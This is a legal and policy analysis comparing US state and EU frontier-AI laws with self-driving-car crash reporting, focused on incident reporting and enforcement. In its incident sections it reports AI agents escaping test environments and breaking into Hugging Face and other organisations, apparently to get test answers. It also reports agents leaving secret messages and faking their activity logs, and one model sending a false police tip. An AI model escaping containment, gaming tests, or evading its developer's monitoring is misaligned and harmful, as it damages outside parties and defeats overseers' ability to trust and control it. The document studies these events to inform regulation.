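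Those 30 days run from the date of the change, so a company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule, and publish the new text and its reasons four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until it posted the replacement, but the statute is unclear on this.

The state laws also don't set a standard for how strict a framework must be. A developer that promises to pause if it can't make a model safe has to keep that promise, while a rival that promises only to "consider" a pause can lawfully carry on. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers all ten required subjects, including internal use, but is as weak as most of those that Stelling and colleagues graded.

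The penalty may encourage developers to write weaker frameworks, since the attorney general can enforce every precise promise. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its voluntary commitments in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later it dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy, which the statute did not require. SB 53 bans misleading statements about both documents, but it requires Anthropic to comply only with the Frontier Compliance Framework.

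### How the states would find a breach

California has given its Office of Emergency Services little power to look for violations. Developers send it incident reports and, every three months by default, summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally. The office must review the incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a developer's premises or test a model, as NHTSA can with a carmaker and its cars.

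California relies instead on employees to report problems. Its law protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If it does, they can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. This could work well, since more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging that the company left out of its reports. But an engineer without those risk responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

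New York's act has no such provisions, but it creates a new office to regulate developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and large developers pay the office's running costs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the office write regulations and consider new reporting requirements. The office could therefore demand more information after an incident without waiting for the legislature, whereas California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes.

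Illinois has gone furthest on verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. This requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

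The auditor then reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, any material departures from it, and the quality of the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the company redact even the version that the state can access.

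Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is right about compliance, but an auditor can truthfully report that a company fully complied with a weak framework. The company also chooses its auditor, who may have an incentive to be lenient in order to be rehired the next year. Still, SB 315 gives the auditor a legal right to see the evidence, whereas METR has access at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

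### The EU's duties and the code of practice

The EU AI Act regulates risk as well as documentation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, training with more than 10²³ operations is a sign that a model may be general-purpose. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presents systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as presenting systemic risk. It was reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold in 2026.

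Providers of systemic-risk models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks. They must also assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Because providers must mitigate risks, the Commission could find that a company faithfully following a lax framework had not done enough, whereas California could do little about such a company.

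The Commission also has better enforcement tools. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask the provider to fix a problem or take the model off the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider for refusing access or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

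A duty to mitigate risks is vague, so the EU created a code of practice that explains how a company can meet it. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that signs that chapter writes a safety framework, as California also requires, but the code specifies more of its contents. The company must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also define in advance which risks it would accept, the area where Stelling and colleagues found existing frameworks weakest. The AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. The state laws require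 companies to publish their frameworks but don't make any regulator responsible for judging them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

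Signing the code is voluntary, but providers have the same legal duties either way, so Meta has to test its systemic-risk models and reduce their risks just as Google does. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the provider has to explain its own method and why it works as well as the code. xAI has to do this for copyright and transparency. The Commission has suggested comparing the method with the code measure by measure, and has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

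Signing the code gives a provider a more predictable way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but not immunity. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for providers that meet official European standards. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code. The Act doesn't specify whether that raises or lowers the fine, but presumably a company would benefit only if it kept its commitments.

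### Three developers, four laws

All four laws apply to a large American developer such as OpenAI. It can use one framework in all three states, because all three require it to cover the same subjects. But a single serious event could require separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the Commission, with different deadlines. OpenAI must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold, which may happen while it is still training the model.

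Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer promising to test for biological risks, earns $490 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a basic report with details including the release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to mention any safety test. It doesn't need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. It must report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

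However, Tarn would face no civil penalties under these acts for ignoring its duties, because all three impose them only on large developers. Its duty to report incidents is binding but has no penalty of its own, which makes it closer to a voluntary commitment than to the crash reporting order. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois do cover smaller developers, and California's attorney general might try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

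European law, by contrast, has no revenue threshold, so Tarn would have the same duties as OpenAI if it offered the model there. Its maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million, because three per cent of its turnover would be only $14.7 million.

Revenue is an odd measure of danger. The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so if Tarn's revenue jumped to $2 billion in 2027, it would still count as small until January 2028. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products might never count as large. But a small laboratory controlled by a large technology company does count, because the law adds its owner's revenue. The threshold protects companies that can't afford a compliance department, but it is based on the assumption that any company able to spend heavily on training will soon have large sales.

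The hardest case is a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model's weights. Suppose a Chinese company with ample revenue publicly posts the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't require the company to be based in California, and making a model available for copying counts as deploying it. The RAISE Act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, which would include a copy on a server in Manhattan. The company therefore probably owes the same reports and frameworks as OpenAI. But if it has no American office, staff or assets, an attorney general may struggle to bring it to court, let alone collect a penalty.

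Article 2 in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) also covers providers outside the EU that place models on its market. A free licence exempts some models from documentation duties, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A foreign provider of such a model must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, and European businesses and hosting sites would probably stop using it. But nobody could retrieve the copies already on people's computers. The developer also couldn't fix those copies with a remote software update, which is NHTSA's remedy for a defective robotaxi fleet, because it no longer controls them.

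A capable model can also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the states' threshold. V3 nonetheless rivalled leading American models on many tests. Larger Chinese models may well cross the thresholds, but a threshold based on computing power will miss developers that train capable models with less of it.

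State laws count the computing power a developer adds to an existing model, but don't clearly explain when someone who downloads and modifies a model becomes its developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, stating that those who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing power than that.

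### Models used only inside the company

The state laws partly cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

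The public learns much less. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. If the developer keeps the model to itself, it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company that the model exists. The summaries it sends to the state are confidential and exempt from public records laws. California's legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness a hacker could exploit, but not obviously a reason to withhold how many models failed an assessment.

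EU law is less clear. A developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service may count as having placed the model on the market. An exception covers purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. A developer whose staff in Paris use an unreleased frontier model would therefore probably have duties under the Act. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the developer has a better argument that it hasn't placed the model on the EU market.

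### Enforcement by December 2026

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). From January 2027, California must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state will anonymise and combine the cases, so readers may learn how many there were but not which companies were involved.

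The first major test of these laws has come in Europe. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments during assessments of their hacking ability. The models reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The victims were Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and three other firms. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

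Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. Those who think it does not argue that the companies were doing research. The Act excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, but that hardly describes a model the company means to sell. A second exclusion is more promising for the companies because it covers research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market.

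The Act limits that exclusion in two ways. The exclusion no longer applies if a company tests a model it already sells. It also never covers "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. Hacking a company has effects outside the laboratory, but OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they were running laboratory tests that went wrong. On the wording alone, their argument may be the stronger one.

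The Commission's stronger argument is that providers must mitigate systemic risks stemming from a model's development. If everything before release were exempt, it would be hard to see what that duty covered. The two provisions are consistent if a provider becomes accountable for how it developed a model once the model is on the market, so the case may depend on which models escaped and whether the companies later released them. Timing could also matter, because the duties began in August 2025 but the power to impose fines began a year later.

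Whatever the answer, both companies have to be careful in their replies because they sell other models in Europe. A misleading reply to a formal request for information can bring a separate fine, also up to 3% of turnover.

### Objections to the laws and replies

The three state acts differ, but so far only slightly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common regulatory model, with nearly identical definitions and thresholds. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Companies and their lawyers often object that state laws produce a patchwork, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as adding to one. This objection would become much stronger if a fourth state defined a frontier model differently or banned something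 that another state allowed.

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, answered that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. All three state acts allow a developer to meet at least its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent or stricter. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August 2025 to go further and treat companies that had signed the EU's code as complying with California's rules, but SB 53 doesn't do that. There is a separate dispute over whether Congress should override the state laws altogether.

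When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A threshold based on computing power is useful because a company can calculate the figure before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. The legislature would have to adopt them, while the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new Act.

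Meta and other companies have a different complaint about the EU. They say its broad duties and detailed guidance leave them unsure what is legal and discourage new products. The state laws are easier to comply with because each company writes its own rules, but for the same reason they guarantee little. A regulator needs some discretion to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and companies will find it hard to predict how the regulator will use it. The code of practice reduces this uncertainty, but only for companies willing to follow it.

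Critics who want stricter rules object that the state laws mainly require companies to describe what they already do. The California legislature anticipated this objection in its findings, where it acknowledged that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care and that the state may need further legislation for smaller companies. Disclosure can be a reasonable start, as with self-driving cars, but only if regulators use the information to write better rules, and SB 53 does not require anyone in California to judge whether a published framework would work.

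## AI incident reports compared with crash reports

Incident reporting is the part of the new AI laws most like NHTSA's crash reporting order, since both require a company to tell an authority soon after something goes wrong. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the law did not require a report.

For a reporting duty to work, people must be able to recognise the event, the company must find out about it, and there must be a deadline and an authority that can act on the report. Someone must also measure exposure, meaning how many chances the event had to happen, because otherwise nobody can tell whether ten reports are a lot.

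| | Self-driving car crash | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable event | Any impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury | Mostly deaths, injuries and very large losses |
| Company that learns of it | The car's sensors, police, other drivers and journalists can all alert it | Often only the developer can find it, by searching its own records |
| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes, the next month for most others | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, "without undue delay" in the EU |
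| Authority that can act | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall | State offices can pass the report on; the European Commission can restrict a model |
| Measure of exposure | Miles driven, which NHTSA can demand in an investigation | No agreed unit |

Legislators have copied the deadline without much trouble. The other four are harder to copy, starting with the definition of the event.

### What counts as a reportable AI incident

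NHTSA says that it made its definition of a crash "both broad and objective" so that companies would not have to make subjective judgement calls. California's SB 53 requires several such calls. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
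- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under this definition to report the theft until someone got hurt. The second category covers only catastrophes, which the government would probably already know about.

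The states differ more on how certain the developer must be. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, while New York's legislators secured a requirement to report when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. NHTSA requires even less certainty, since an unverified allegation of a crash is enough.

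The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which it defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

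### The incidents of 2026 under these definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 that tested these definitions. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so only the California and EU laws could have required a report.

| Event | Did the law require a report? | If so, to whom and by when | What people disclosed voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | California's emergency office says no, though this is arguable; unclear in the EU | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days from discovery; EU AI Office, five days under the code | OpenAI published an account and let outsiders investigate |
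| Claude models entered four organisations' systems | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | The same | Anthropic published two accounts and notified everyone affected |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of a British government test | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | The same | The testers published a report, and Anthropic followed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | Almost certainly not | Nobody | Anthropic told the police and published a report |

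OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. Its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the test answers. According to KQED, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and described a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI called the event a "significant security incident".

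On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody was hurt and the known financial damage was limited, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but could not tell from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company, so the exemption for evaluations arguably did not apply. They were least sure that the event demonstrated a materially increased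 risk of catastrophe.

The case for a duty to report has become stronger since Snow gave his opinion. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published an investigation conducted with OpenAI's permission. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. SB 53 names a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control as two routes to a catastrophe, and this event involved both. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is far from killing 50 people. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

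If the duty did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If counted from 21 July, when OpenAI told the public, the deadline would have been 5 August. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, so the deadline may have been weeks earlier. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the report would have been due by 24 July at the latest.

The answer in Europe depends partly on facts that were not public. At the time of KQED's report, it was unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they took personal data, the incident might have breached rules that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice is more helpful, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category and OpenAI has signed it. However, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests of this kind.

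OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins at outside organisations when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January, when SB 53 was already in force.

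California's definition probably does not cover these four incidents. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that relies on a false description of its surroundings is not deceiving its developer. This makes the incidents less alarming as evidence about the model, but no less serious for the organisations whose systems Claude entered.

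The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found another case when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. SB 53's four categories cover unauthorised action against outsiders only if it involves serious enough harm or deception of the developer.

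The Philadelphia case was much less serious. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a police form with a false claim that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, CBS News reports. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

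No part of SB 53's definition fits this. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not count as a frontier model, in which case the law only encourages the company to report incidents involving it. Yet a false tip could waste detectives' time or distress a victim's family, and a model that sent thousands could seriously damage a police force. Philadelphia's police said technology companies must take all necessary steps to prevent false submissions.

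### What voluntary disclosure left out

The public learned a good deal about these events even though the law probably required little or no disclosure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, described other cases, some on US government websites, in which Claude had submitted a form it should not have or worked around a restriction. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. In September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

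But the companies decided what to include. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, because they had asked it not to and it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to check. OpenAI's limits on its outside investigators are more troubling. It confined them to activity between 26 June and 13 July, despite the irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. As a result, the best independent report on the hack does not cover what OpenAI knew in May or what it did about it.

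Mission Local also notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. A company that has published one frank account can still leave out another event. Under a reporting mandate, such an omission could be a violation. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary disclosure puts the most open companies under more scrutiny than the least cooperative ones.

### Incidents that only the developer can see

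A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and witnesses, so NHTSA can check company reports against outside sources. An AI incident, by contrast, may leave only one entry among millions in the developer's logs.

Outsiders detected some of the 2026 events. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in, and the British institute was running its own test. But the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months without knowing that an AI model had written it. No one, including Anthropic, noticed Anthropic's January break-in for about seven months.

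California lets members of the public report incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could have used it, but Cal OES is required to review developers' reports but not the public's. A victim often can't tell which company's model was responsible, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to notify the victim, although other laws on computer intrusion or personal data might.

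California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so developers have an incentive not to search their logs. Carmakers have the same incentive with driver assistance systems, but outsiders find many of their crashes. A useful AI rule would therefore require large developers to keep logs and search them for specified events. This is feasible for the largest companies. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has also built a tool that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

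### Near misses and the problem of counting

NHTSA can reasonably ignore near misses. Companies report thousands of crashes every year, including many that only damage property, so investigators can find a fault before it kills many people. Investigators can't learn about AI catastrophes this way, because none has happened and even one would be too many. If one in 1,000 escapes from a test environment led to a catastrophe, an authority that heard only about catastrophes would miss an average of 999 warnings before its first report.

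An airline crash in December 1974 shows what sharing near misses can prevent. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. Something similar happened with AI in 2026, though no one died. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and by then Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems.

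Near misses, however, are harder to define than crashes and harder to turn into a rate. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The British institute found unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. The institute had switched on internet access and was counting a wider range of actions, so the difference doesn't mean that Mythos 5 was thousands of times more dangerous than earlier models. If Anthropic divided its four break-ins by all 481 million transcripts in its second search, the rate would fall to one in 120 million.

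A mile is also an imperfect unit, but its length is fixed, so nobody can make it 2,500 times longer by redefining it. For AI agents, a better measure might be the hours they spend working with access to outside systems. Large developers could add this figure to the summaries of internal-use risks they already send to California. But an hour of hacking exercises would be much riskier than an hour of editing documents, so the authority would need separate totals for different kinds of work.

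### What an authority can do with a report

A crash report can lead to an investigation and then a recall. California's emergency office can send an AI incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer withdraw a model or stop a test. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack, while members of Congress have demanded the company's records with little success.

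A recall power would not cover models that exist only inside the company, because there is no product to call back from customers. For these models, an authority would need the power to suspend a type of test or internal use until the developer had fixed the environment. The strongest objection is that a mistaken order could stop a company from finding out how dangerous its model is, which was the purpose of OpenAI's test. Short suspensions with a quick right of appeal would reduce that risk.

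The reports also contain too little for an authority to act on. A developer must give California the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance information publisher. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face hack, including how strong the containment was, what instructions the models had, when OpenAI noticed and how soon it warned the victim. A short first report is sensible during an emergency, but only if someone can demand the rest later. NHTSA's investigators can compel further answers after a crash report.

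### Proposals for AI incident reporting

The simplest improvement would be to require reports before anyone is hurt. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have done this. It would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the OpenAI hack. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack increased that risk.

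A law could leave less room for dispute by listing the events that require a report, such as when someone steals a frontier model's weights, or when a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, gets out of a test environment, or falsifies its own logs. Such a law would have covered the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's four break-ins without anyone having to decide what a model intended or how close the incident came to catastrophe. It would not have covered the Philadelphia tip, which went through a public form that anyone may fill in.

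California's emergency office reasonably doesn't want a report of every security problem at an AI company. Models may attempt to break rules so often that individual reports of failed attempts would be useless. Arnold and Llerena suggest rapid notices only for the most severe events and periodic reports for less urgent ones. Developers could report completed break-ins individually and give quarterly totals for attempts that their safeguards blocked. NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash filings a year, so an office with the right staff should be able to handle a few hundred AI reports.

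A broader duty could also discourage testing, since the company that tests most aggressively will find the most to report. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. The minimum requirements matter more, because a company that can avoid reporting by not looking for problems has little need for anonymity.

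Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would give people another reason to come forward. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot promptly reports, but not for accidents or crimes. Companies must still report accidents separately.

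An independent body for AI could take reports from engineers as well as companies, remove the names and warn other developers within days. Current state laws offer only part of this. They keep incident reports out of public records, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes of New York's law, but California will publish only anonymised totals once a year, which is too slow to help another developer whose test environment has the same flaw.

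Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company had the incident. Companies might also use the system to hide events the public ought to know about. The aviation rules suggest an answer, which is to protect reports of near misses but not of break-ins that harm outsiders, and to require the developer to notify every victim. Publishing technical details could also help attackers, so the body would sometimes have to warn developers privately before telling the public.

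Reports also need to reach officials who understand them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. Arnold and Llerena want states to share more with the federal government, which has more national security expertise, and note that the EU AI Act allows confidential exchanges with other countries. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, but a report does little good if it stays in an emergency office with no authority over the model.

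OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. But SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office add new kinds of incident by regulation, so the legislature would have to change the definition to add them.

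## Federal bills and the overriding of state law

California's legislature could widen SB 53's definition of an incident, but Congress could pre-empt the whole act, meaning override it with federal law. Congress can pre-empt state rules by replacing them with federal ones or by forbidding states to regulate a subject that no federal rule covers. Members of Congress have proposed pre-emption for both self-driving cars and frontier AI. In both fields, states wrote binding rules while federal policy relied heavily on voluntary measures.

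### How states filled the gap on self-driving cars

In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers, register cars and write traffic laws. A self-driving car doesn't fit this division because its driver is part of the vehicle. Federal law already pre-empts state standards that differ from a federal safety standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. But no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so the states have been able to make their own rules.

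Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which opens the cars to the public. Applicants need $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. For most of that time, companies also had to report every collision to the DMV within 10 days. Those still testing had to report each year how far their cars had driven and how often the safety driver had taken over. The takeover counts were a poor measure of safety, because a company could improve its figures by testing on easy roads. But California was collecting mileage years before NHTSA declined to add it to the crash reports.

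A state that issues a permit can also restrict it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that the department did this by restricting Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits.

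Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Because there was no crash, the federal crash reporting order would not have required Waymo to report them. Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the DMV said the November incursions happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

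NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments gave it no comparable power. A company could describe how its cars handled roadworks, as the 2017 guidance suggested, and face no consequences if the description was wrong. NHTSA can order a recall only after establishing that a defect exists, whereas in California Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem. The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, while Avride's recall came 106 days after NHTSA opened its investigation. California's order was also narrower than a recall, because Waymo's cars could keep operating on ordinary streets.

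California has no authority over freeways in other states. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, and it paused them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo itself decided to pause the trips outside California, and it can resume them when it chooses.

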